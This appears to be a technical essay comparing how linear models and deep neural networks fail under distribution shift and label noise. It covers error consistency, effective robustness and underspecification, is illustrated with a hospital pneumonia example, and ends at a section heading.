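# Do neural networks fail in the same ways as linear models?

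## Linear models, deep networks and the failures in question

A linear model predicts by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. A deep neural network runs its inputs through several layers of such sums, with a non-linear function between layers. Training sets the weights of every layer. A person can understand the weights of standard linear models such as logistic and ridge regression by reading them, but nobody can do this with a deep network's weights.

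Linear models and deep networks appear to fail in similar ways. Both lose accuracy when the data change, rely on features that later stop being predictive, and perform worse when labels are wrong. The question is whether these are the same failures or different ones with similar symptoms. If they are the same, what statisticians know about logistic regression, including how to fix its failures, also applies to deep networks; otherwise, that knowledge could be misleading.

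Suppose a hospital wants to use admission records to predict which patients have pneumonia. Each record lists the patient's age, temperature, oxygen saturation, some blood values, and whether the chest X-ray came from the portable machine that staff bring to patients too ill to walk.

### From a weighted sum to a hidden layer

Logistic regression gives a record x with d features the score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

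and turns the score into a probability, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))). If the weight on the portable machine is 0.8, a portable X-ray multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by e^0.8, about 2.2, whatever else the record holds. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over n past patients, with y = 1 for pneumonia and y = 0 otherwise:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

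Having one weight per feature makes a linear model easy to read but limits what it can represent. For example, fever and an unusually low temperature may both raise the risk, but a model with a single weight on temperature can only predict that risk rises with temperature or that it falls. To capture both effects, someone has to add columns by hand, such as "degrees above 38" and "degrees below 36".

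A network with one hidden layer can build such columns during training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write it, up to a scaling factor, as

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), for j = 1, …, N

Each of the N hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Including a constant among the inputs gives the units thresholds, so one unit can compute max(0, temperature − 38) and another max(0, 36 − temperature).

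If hⱼ(x) is the output of unit j, the network's score is a₁h₁(x) + … + a_N h_N(x), which is the logistic regression score with h in place of x. So the last layer is a linear model whose inputs are features learned in training. Extra hidden layers make h more complex but don't change this last step. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) writes that most model classes compute w·φ(x), with functions φ fixed beforehand, while a neural network computes w·φ(x, v), where v is a large set of further parameters that are also learned.

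Treating the last layer separately from the hidden layers has practical uses. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) retrained only the last layer of image classifiers that relied on backgrounds, using a small dataset in which background and object were no longer correlated. This matched or beat methods that needed far more computation on benchmarks for this problem. The hidden layers had already learned the relevant features, but the last layer had put too much weight on background features.

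### Between the two

A model can be linear in its inputs or linear in the numbers that training adjusts. Logistic regression's score is linear in both senses, an ordinary deep network is linear in neither, and several families of models are linear in only one.

| Family | What training adjusts | Linear in the inputs? | Linear in what training adjusts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | one weight per feature | yes | yes |
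| Random features | weights on random hidden units | no | yes |
| Kernel machine | weights on similarities to past examples | no | yes |
| Network with linear activations | every layer | yes | no |
| Extremely wide network | every layer, each weight very slightly | no | yes, in the limit |
| Ordinary deep network | every layer | no | no |

A random features model draws the hidden weights wⱼ at random and trains only the second layer, as *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) describes. Such models often predict worse than trained two-layer networks, and *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) attributes this to the untrained first layer.

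A kernel machine predicts with Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k is a fixed similarity function, so a new patient's score depends on which past patients resemble them. The similarity k(x, x′) equals an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) of fixed features, sometimes infinitely many, so a kernel machine is also a linear model, linear in those features. Wilson notes that models with fixed basis functions can be more flexible than any network that fits in memory, so flexibility alone does not set deep networks apart.

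In a network with linear activations, stacking layers adds nothing to what the model can represent. Without the nonlinearity σ, a two-layer network computes W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, a single weighted sum. The extra layer does change training, because the parameters now multiply one another. Theorists use these networks as a test bed. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse one mathematically and then check the results on ResNet-18, an ordinary image network.

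The NTK in that title is the neural tangent kernel, and it needs a little more explanation. Let θ₀ be a network's random starting weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the result:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. It depends on x non-linearly, but for any given x, the starting weights alone determine its value. It therefore acts as a long vector of fixed features, and training fits a linear model on them. The similarity function for these features, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel.

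*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, K converges to a definite function and stays constant throughout training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network is equivalent to kernel regression with this kernel. Roughly, the network has so many weights that each needs to change only slightly. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, measured these changes by training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank as one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and as one over the width in the middle layers.

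The kernel also determines the order in which a very wide network fits patterns in its data. Under squared error, the component of the training error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues early and the rest more slowly.

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to networks in use. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between real networks and their linearised versions at practical sizes, though they also cite the objection that the infinite-width regime may be too simple for realistic networks. The objection is strong because the features never change in the infinite-width limit, and changing the features is most of what a hidden layer is for. An NTK theorem about a failure is a theorem about a linear model with elaborate features, so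 whether ordinary networks share the failure still has to be tested.

Gradient-boosted trees are a third family, outside this line. They add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They are strong competitors on tables like the hospital's. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, as its comparison model because LightGBM ranks consistently near the top on a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets. If a comparison leaves out trees, it is easy to attribute to depth what any flexible non-linear model would do.

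### When the data change

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. If the hospital tests its model on patients held back at random from the training years, the test is ID. Patients from another town's hospital are OOD. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Each distribution can be split into P(x), how often each kind of record turns up, and P(y | x), how likely pneumonia is given the record.

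**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y | x). If a retirement village opens nearby, the average patient becomes older, but an 80-year-old with given readings is as likely to have pneumonia as before. A model that has learned P(y | x) correctly everywhere would still give every patient the right probability. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that a model too rigid for that may fit only the region where training patients were common. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes a definition without the condition that P(y | x) stays the same, but keeping the condition seems better because it separates two different causes of error.

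In a **diversity shift**, test cases come from a region that the training data did not cover. For example, the hospital trains its model on adults and then opens a children's ward. Engineers can often correct a covariate shift by giving more weight to the kinds of training patients that have become common, but that doesn't help here because the training data contains no children.

**Correlation shift** breaks the link between a feature and the label. In the training years, the sickest patients were X-rayed with the portable machine, so its use predicted pneumonia fairly well. Then the main X-ray room closed for repairs, and everybody got the portable machine. Use of the portable machine is a spurious feature, meaning that its link to the label breaks under the shift. Oxygen saturation is a core feature, because its link holds in both periods.

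Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned diversity and correlation shift into quantities. Let p and q be the training and test distributions of the features z that do not determine the label. Diversity shift is half the integral of |p(z) − q(z)| over values that occur in only one of the two. Correlation shift covers the values that occur in both:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

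Both quantities range from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all patients get a portable X-ray in each period, and in training 90% of them have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the rest. If the link then disappears and the rate is 50% in both groups, D_cor is 0.4. If the link reverses, D_cor is 0.8. Ye and colleagues estimated the two quantities for existing image benchmarks and found that most were dominated by one kind of shift. An OOD result from a single benchmark therefore usually reflects only that kind.

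Sometimes P(y | x) itself changes, for instance when two hospitals grade the same scan by different rules. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift and identifies no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating again. A model fitted to the old rule, whether linear or deep, will be wrong under the new one.

### When the records are wrong

Label noise means wrong labels in the data. In simple cases, a table T describes the noise, where T_ij is the probability that a patient of true class i has label j. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) defines the noise as symmetric if all the off-diagonal entries are equal, and asymmetric if they differ. A clerk who ticks the wrong box for 5% of patients, whether ill or healthy, produces symmetric noise. Trainees who miss 20% of pneumonias and diagnose pneumonia in 2% of healthy patients produce asymmetric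 noise.

Real mistakes also depend on the patient, since a faint shadow on the lung is easier to miss than a dense one. For this reason, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) models the chance of a wrong label as depending on both x and y. Wrong labels are common in medicine. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the expertise that annotation requires and to differences between doctors.

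Input noise is error in the features, such as when a thermometer randomly reads half a degree high or low. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) classifies it as covariate shift. This is slightly loose, because a noisy reading is also less informative about the illness, so P(y | x) for the recorded x changes too.

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. With 500 patients and 2,000 measurements on each, a linear model generally has enough free weights to do this. A neural network can interpolate and still predict well. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that linear classifiers can too, under certain conditions.

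### Two expectations

Some people expect a deep network to be a different kind of object, with failures of its own. In the words of the forum post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, "Neural networks aren't linear—that's the whole point." Wilson thinks learned features are largely what sets networks apart, and adds a stranger property called mode connectivity, which means that separately trained networks are connected by simple paths through weight space along which the training loss stays near zero.

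Others expect most failures to come from fitting data by minimising average error, which both kinds of model do. The same two authors give evidence for this. Wilson uses simple linear models to reproduce several behaviours that researchers had thought peculiar to deep learning, including double descent, where test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. The forum post's author concedes that linear regression has a good record on such broad patterns, at least against fairly shallow networks, but calls the proposed explanation a "hot take".

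The gradients show what each side has hold of. Pass the network's score through the same probability formula, and gradient descent changes a weight in logistic regression and a last-layer weight in the network according to

∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ  and  ∂L/∂aⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) hⱼ(xᵢ)

In both, a feature gains weight when it goes with the errors that remain in the training data. Neither expression contains anything about whether the portable machine will still go with pneumonia next year, and a mislabelled patient enters both sums like any other. That much is common to the two kinds of model. But a hidden unit's own weights follow a different rule,

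(1/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ

which has no counterpart in logistic regression. Through it, the same errors reshape the features themselves. Average error can explain why a spurious feature receives weight, and still leave open which features a deep network has available to weight in the first place. So the two expectations can each be right about different failures. It also depends on what "same" means, since two models can lose equal accuracy while misdiagnosing different patients, and for different reasons.

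## What counts as the same failure, and how to set up a fair comparison

When two models "fail in the same way", they may lose the same amount of accuracy, get the same cases wrong, or go wrong for the same reason. Each of these can hold without the other two, though evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

### Equal losses, shared errors, shared causes

Suppose the hospital's logistic regression and its network each diagnose 90% of patients correctly in the training years and 80% the year after. In that later year, a cold winter brings in many elderly pneumonia patients with low temperatures, and the main X-ray room closes, so every patient is X-rayed on the portable machine. The regression has a positive weight on temperature and almost none on the machine, so it misses the patients with low temperatures. The network has learned that both high and low temperatures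 are dangerous, but it also treats the portable machine as a sign of pneumonia, so it diagnoses pneumonia in people who don't have it. Both models lose 10 percentage points of accuracy, but they fail on different patients and for different reasons.

Copies of one network can lose the same amount of accuracy on a new dataset and still give different answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ImageNet and 25.9% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied settings and positions, and it barely differed between copies on either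 dataset. Yet two copies typically gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong answers, so the figures overstate how often one copy succeeded where another failed.

Two models can also misdiagnose the same patients but differ in how much accuracy they lost and why. Suppose the regression and the network both get the same 200 of the next 1,000 patients wrong, all of them elderly people with low temperatures. Both are now 80% accurate. If the regression was 85% accurate before and the network 92%, the regression has lost 5 points and the network 12. The regression may fail because it has only a single weight on temperature, while the network may fail because its training records included almost no patients with low temperatures. In that case, another thousand records of such patients would fix the network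 but do little for the regression.

Identical output doesn't establish that two models use the same method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) illustrate this in *Beyond accuracy* with Quicksort and Mergesort, which turn any list into the same sorted list by different procedures. They still consider shared errors necessary for a shared strategy, so they infer that two models use different strategies if they share no more errors than chance would produce.

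That is reasonable for whole strategies, but two models can share a single defect and differ in everything else. Imagine that both of the hospital's models rely on the portable machine. The regression adds the same amount to everyone's score, which pushes borderline patients of all ages over the threshold. The network relies on the machine only for patients under 50, but much more heavily. Once everybody gets a portable X-ray, the two models misdiagnose mostly different people and lose different amounts of accuracy, even though the same spurious feature causes both sets of errors.

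D'Amour and colleagues found a real case of this with BERT, a language model. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, changing only the seeds. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models could take a shortcut by associating professions with men or women. They used this shortcut to very different degrees. The correlation between the strength of these associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while performance on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

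Predictions are enough to compute losses and shared errors, but establishing a cause takes an experiment. The most useful one is to change one thing and see whether both models recover. If the hospital retrains both models on records where portable X-rays are equally common among ill and healthy patients, and both regain their accuracy, the portable machine probably caused both failures. The change has to be narrow, because more data of every kind helps most models, whatever caused their failures.

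Which sense of "same failure" matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants to use the regression to check the network needs to know whether they misdiagnose the same patients. An engineer who hopes to apply a fix for one model to the other needs to know whether the two fail for the same reason.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most cases simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore correct for chance. If models A and B have accuracies p_A and p_B and their errors fall independently, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is

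c_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Let c_obs be the share on which this actually happens. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers also use to compare human raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, 1 means they err on exactly the same items, and a negative value means their errors overlap less than they would by chance.

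Suppose that on 1,000 test items, A errs on 100 and B on 200. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they share 80 errors, the counts are:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 780 | 120 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

Observed agreement is 0.86, so κ = 0.12 / 0.26 = 0.46. If the two models shared only 20 errors, agreement would fall to 0.74 and κ would be 0. We would expect 20 shared errors by chance, because B errs on a fifth of all items and would therefore err on a fifth of the 100 items that A gets wrong.

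Kappa can't reach 1 here. Even if B misses all 100 of the examples A misses, agreement is only 0.90 and kappa is 0.62. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers have computed kappa for pairs with vastly different accuracies, where it has to be low. If one model makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. This matters a great deal when comparing linear models with deep networks, because their accuracies on images often differ widely.

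Klein and colleagues also give kappa a concrete meaning. If model B copies whether model A was right or wrong on a random share of the items, and errs at random on the rest at the same rate as A, then kappa equals the share it copied. For instance, two models that each err on 200 of 1,000 items and have a kappa of 0.5 share 120 errors, 100 in the copied half and 20 by chance in the other half. When the models' accuracies differ, the share depends on which one copies the other. The kappa of 0.46 above could mean that B copied two-thirds of A's results or that A copied three-eighths of B's.

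Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test items with replacement and recalculated kappa each time. Even with 400 items, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed popular comparisons of vision models with humans, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. For the 0.46 in the example, a standard formula gives an interval from about 0.39 to 0.53.

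Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, identify two further limitations. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. This can't happen with a yes-or-no diagnosis, but it can with 1,000 image classes. Error consistency also ignores how confident the models are. Their alternative, CAPA, asks how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. For each item, this is

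Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the possible answers o

CAPA averages this over the items and then corrects for chance as kappa does, using the average probability each model gives the correct answer.

If one model puts the probability of pneumonia at 51% and the other at 49%, their yes-or-no answers conflict, but CAPA's agreement before the correction is 0.50. With 99% and 51%, the answers match, but the agreement is only 0.51. Uncertainty alone also lowers the score. A model that always gives probabilities of 60% and 40% has an agreement of only 0.52 with itself. A low CAPA between an uncertain linear model and a confident network may therefore come partly from the uncertainty, so it makes sense to report kappa as well.

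### Choosing inputs, settings and models

Logistic regression on pixels differs from a modern image network in its inputs, number of layers, training method and often its training data. If the two fail differently, it's hard to say which of these differences was responsible.

The choice of inputs matters most. The linear model can get the same raw inputs as the network or an embedding, which is the list of features that a network's hidden layers compute. With raw inputs, the comparison includes everything that learned features contribute, but on images the linear model may be so inaccurate that we learn little from its failures under shift. With embeddings, the linear model is much stronger, but it misses any information the network's features leave out. Suppose the hidden layers discard the difference between a faint shadow and a healthy lung. A linear model on those features will miss the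 same patients as the network, and we can't learn anything from this shared failure about logistic regression on ordinary records.

An embedding can also bring in outside data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) fitted linear models to the features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. Those models learned their weights from the task's own data, but their features came from CLIP's pretraining, so "in-distribution" doesn't describe all the data that shaped them. Where possible, it's best to fit linear models to both raw inputs and embeddings. The comparison on raw inputs shows whether learning features changes the failure, and the comparison on embeddings shows how much of the failure comes from the last layer. For hospital records, the raw columns are a natural choice, although a fair test would also include a regression with hand-made columns such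 as "degrees below 36".

Unequal tuning can make either model look fragile. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and the training algorithm for both classical models and networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then tested them all on a newly collected set with the same classes. Settings that raised accuracy on the original set also raised it on the new one, so someone who left one model untuned and looked only at the new set would mistake poor tuning for a weakness under distribution shift.

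Training settings sometimes change how a model fails. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, Miller and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed the relationship between pretrained networks' ID and OOD accuracy. Researchers should therefore tune regularisation for both model families with similar effort, and choose the settings on held-out ID data. Choosing one model's settings on the OOD test set gives it information about the shift that the other model lacks.

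To find out which ingredient changes a failure, researchers can build a ladder of models that adds one at a time:

1. Logistic regression on the raw inputs.
2. A linear network, which adds layers but no non-linearity.
3. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which adds non-linearity and learned features.
4. The same network with more layers.

If a failure first appears in the linear network, layered training is responsible, since the network can only represent the same functions as a linear model. If it first appears when a non-linear hidden layer is added, the cause could be the non-linearity or the layered training. A random features model can separate the two because it has only the non-linearity. Convolutions and pretraining should be added in later comparisons. Lim and colleagues went straight from a linear network to ResNet-18. That is fine for showing that a failure persists,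 but if the two models had behaved differently, it would have been hard to say why.

Experiments on wrong labels need several noise levels, because which model does better can depend on the level. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found this on ImageNet. They removed correctly labelled images from the test set to raise the share of originally mislabelled ones, and scored the models against corrected labels. ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 when the share was 2.9%, but ResNet-18 was ahead once the share passed about 9%. They varied the test set rather than the training labels, but relying on a single level is risky in both cases.

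### Putting a number on the loss

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points, while the first has lost 5. The second model's error rate has also grown by a factor of 2.4, from 10% to 24%, while the first model's has grown by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. The drop in accuracy and the relative growth in errors both favour the first model here, but the two measures can disagree when a linear model and a network start from very different accuracies.

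Neither measure accounts for the starting point, so Taori and colleagues propose effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies before and after the shift, and β gives the accuracy expected after the shift from standard models with the same acc₁. β comes from a line fitted to the accuracies of many standard models. These accuracies fall closer to a line if they are first rescaled, for example with the probit transform, which maps each accuracy to the point on a standard normal distribution with that fraction of the distribution below it.

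Suppose that the shift multiplies the probit value of an ordinary model by 0.7. Here is how the measures would compare for two invented models:

| | Linear model | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before and after | 70% → 60% | 95% → 90% |
| Points lost | 10 | 5 |
| Errors after, divided by errors before | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Accuracy expected after the shift | 64.3% | 87.5% |
| Effective robustness, in points | −4.3 | +2.5 |

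The linear model lost twice as many accuracy points as the network, but the network's errors doubled. Compared with ordinary models that started from the same accuracy, the linear model did worse than expected and the network did better. A paper that reported only one of the middle rows could reach either conclusion, depending on which row it chose, so it should give both accuracies for every model so that readers can calculate the rest.

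A model can gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier with random guesses puts it above the line. Suppose a network in this example is exactly on the line, with 95% in-distribution accuracy and 87.5% OOD accuracy, and we replace half its diagnoses with coin flips. Its accuracies fall to 72.5% and 68.8%, but the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 66.2%, so its effective robustness rises by about 2.5 points. Taori and colleagues guard against this by also measuring relative robustness, which is how much an attempt to make a model more robust changes its OOD accuracy.

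They found that this problem occurs in practice. On a test that used the worst frame from short stretches of video, networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had reduced their accuracy on the shifted data.

Alternatively, one can match the models on ID accuracy, for instance by training the network on less data until it is no better than the linear model. This also lets kappa use its full range. Miller and colleagues found that training on less data kept models on the same line for several image shifts, so matching is fairly harmless there. However, a hospital wouldn't use the weakened network. Stopping training early also weakens the network, but it can limit how many wrong labels the network fits, which would spoil a comparison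 of how the models respond to label noise.

Effective robustness can only be measured against a clear baseline, and some shifts don't have one. When Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%, so no single number is a sensible baseline for them.

The baseline can also be misleading if the models had different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-like models trained on a large set of images and text. Earlier work measured in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet alone, and the CLIP-like models seemed surprisingly robust. Their advantage shrank when Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on several test sets that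 covered all the models' training data. Comparisons that include a linear model built on pretrained features need the same correction.

### Differences between seeds

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 barely differed in accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. D'Amour and colleagues also tested them on ImageNet images with artificial corruptions at the highest intensity. On brightened images, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. On pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so two copies will often differ by 3 points or more. If one trained network beats a linear model by 3 points on pixelated images, the same network trained with a different seed might do worse than the linear model.

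The copies' accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which ones would be more robust. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had about equally reliable predicted probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth.

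A training procedure is **underspecified** if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out in-distribution (ID) data, just as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. These models can behave differently under shift, and the ID test gives no basis for choosing between them. A difference between linear models and networks should therefore count only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. Agreement on errors should also be compared with agreement between seeds. If two copies of a network trained with different seeds have a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a kappa of 0.45 between the network and a linear model of similar accuracy is close to the most one could expect.

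Linear models need a different check. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one best set of weights, so changing the seed has no effect once training has converged. The model can still be underspecified because someone has to choose its features. D'Amour and colleagues show this with polygenic risk scores, which are usually linear models that predict a trait from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so geneticists group them and keep one from each group. They built 1,000 scores for eye pressure by varying which variant they kept from each group, and trained them on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores did about equally well on other British participants but varied far more on non-British ones. A score's performance on British participants barely predicted its performance on non-British ones, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

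Underspecification also occurs in random features models. In a theoretical analysis of very large models, D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models with different random hidden units have the same in-distribution error, but a small shift designed against one can triple its error while barely affecting the other. Since underspecification isn't unique to deep learning, a fair comparison should vary the linear model too, by resampling its training data or swapping closely correlated features.

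The spread between seeds is also evidence about what causes a failure. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, where the best possible predictor for the training data has to use a spurious feature. In one set of skin images, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the image doesn't show, so a model that ignored it would do worse on those data. Every copy of the network should then show the same defect, and so should a linear model if the ink is among its features. If only some copies show a defect, the training data allowed models with and without it, and something arbitrary in training determined which kind resulted.

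### Wrong labels in the test set

Mislabelled test items can make models appear to fail together. If a patient has pneumonia but the record says otherwise, two models that diagnose it correctly will both be marked wrong.

Wrong labels can raise kappa substantially. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 10% of 1,000 patients, with independent errors, so kappa should be 0. If the recorded labels of 60 random patients are then flipped, each model is marked wrong on about 148 patients, and about 58 of these apparent errors are shared. Observed agreement is 0.82, chance agreement is 0.75, and kappa rises to 0.29. Nearly all of this apparent similarity comes from about 49 patients whom both models diagnosed correctly but whose labels were flipped.

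It is realistic for 6% of a test set's labels to be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find test items whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions, then showed each item to five online workers. They estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet, and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. After experts also checked ImageNet images that the algorithm hadn't flagged, the estimate for that dataset rose to nearly 20%, although many of the images counted as errors had more than one suitable label.

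Mistakes in test labels can also inflate the more flexible model's score. On the ImageNet images whose wrong labels workers could correct, NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 models with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn systematic labelling mistakes and repeat them, which raises their scores on a test set with the same mistakes, but they couldn't establish why this happens. They also used a ResNet-50 to find the suspicious ImageNet labels, which could favour networks that resemble it. Still, correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking on ImageNet, so the problem is most serious for comparisons of individual errors.

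Those comparisons are also the easiest to fix. In the pneumonia example, a doctor who rechecked the 58 shared errors would find about 49 of the 60 wrong labels. The doctor should also check a random sample of the remaining cases, to avoid correcting only those that make the models look alike.

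## How far accuracy falls when the data change

On many image datasets, a linear model loses about as much accuracy under a distribution shift as the trend among deep networks would predict from its accuracy on the original distribution. Most of the evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models. These included many designs of deep network, linear classifiers (logistic regression, ridge regression and linear support vector machines), and other non-linear methods such as kernel machines, nearest neighbours, random forests and random features. The classical models, both linear and non-linear, all took raw pixels as input.

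For each shift, they fitted a line to the models' ID and OOD accuracies on the probit scale. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected by repeating CIFAR-10's procedure | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second repeat | 1,060 | 0.997 |
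| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

A standard ResNet's accuracy is 8 or 9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, even though the collectors of CIFAR-10.1 tried to copy the original procedure. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like this one, in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy to within one point for any model that minimises average error on the training set alone.

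On CIFAR-10, ResNets were at the top of the line and ridge regression stayed at the low-accuracy end, even when its penalty ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰ and its training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images.

ImageNet is a stricter test because they fitted the line only to standard networks, then added the classical models, including a linear model trained by least squares on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The classical models were fairly close to the networks' line on ImageNet-V2, sketches and artistic renditions. They were further from it on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

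The agreement is less impressive for very weak models, because any classifier that guesses among ten classes is right about 10% of the time on both datasets. The closer a linear model's accuracy is to guessing, the less we can learn from its place on the line.

### One line, different losses

Models on the same line can lose very different amounts of accuracy. Here is the earlier example, in which a shift multiplies probit values by 0.7, extended to four models that are exactly on the line:

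| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Points lost | Errors after, divided by errors before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 76.6% | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

All four models have an effective robustness of zero, meaning that their accuracy on the changed data is what we would predict from their in-distribution accuracy alone. So if the 70% model is a logistic regression and the 95% model is a neural network, we can't learn anything about depth from the differences between them.

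The growth in errors still matters in practice. A hospital that tested the 95% model would plan for 5 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients and get 12 or 13. With the regression, it would plan for 30 and get 36, which is closer to the plan but many more errors in total.

### Why the models fall on a line

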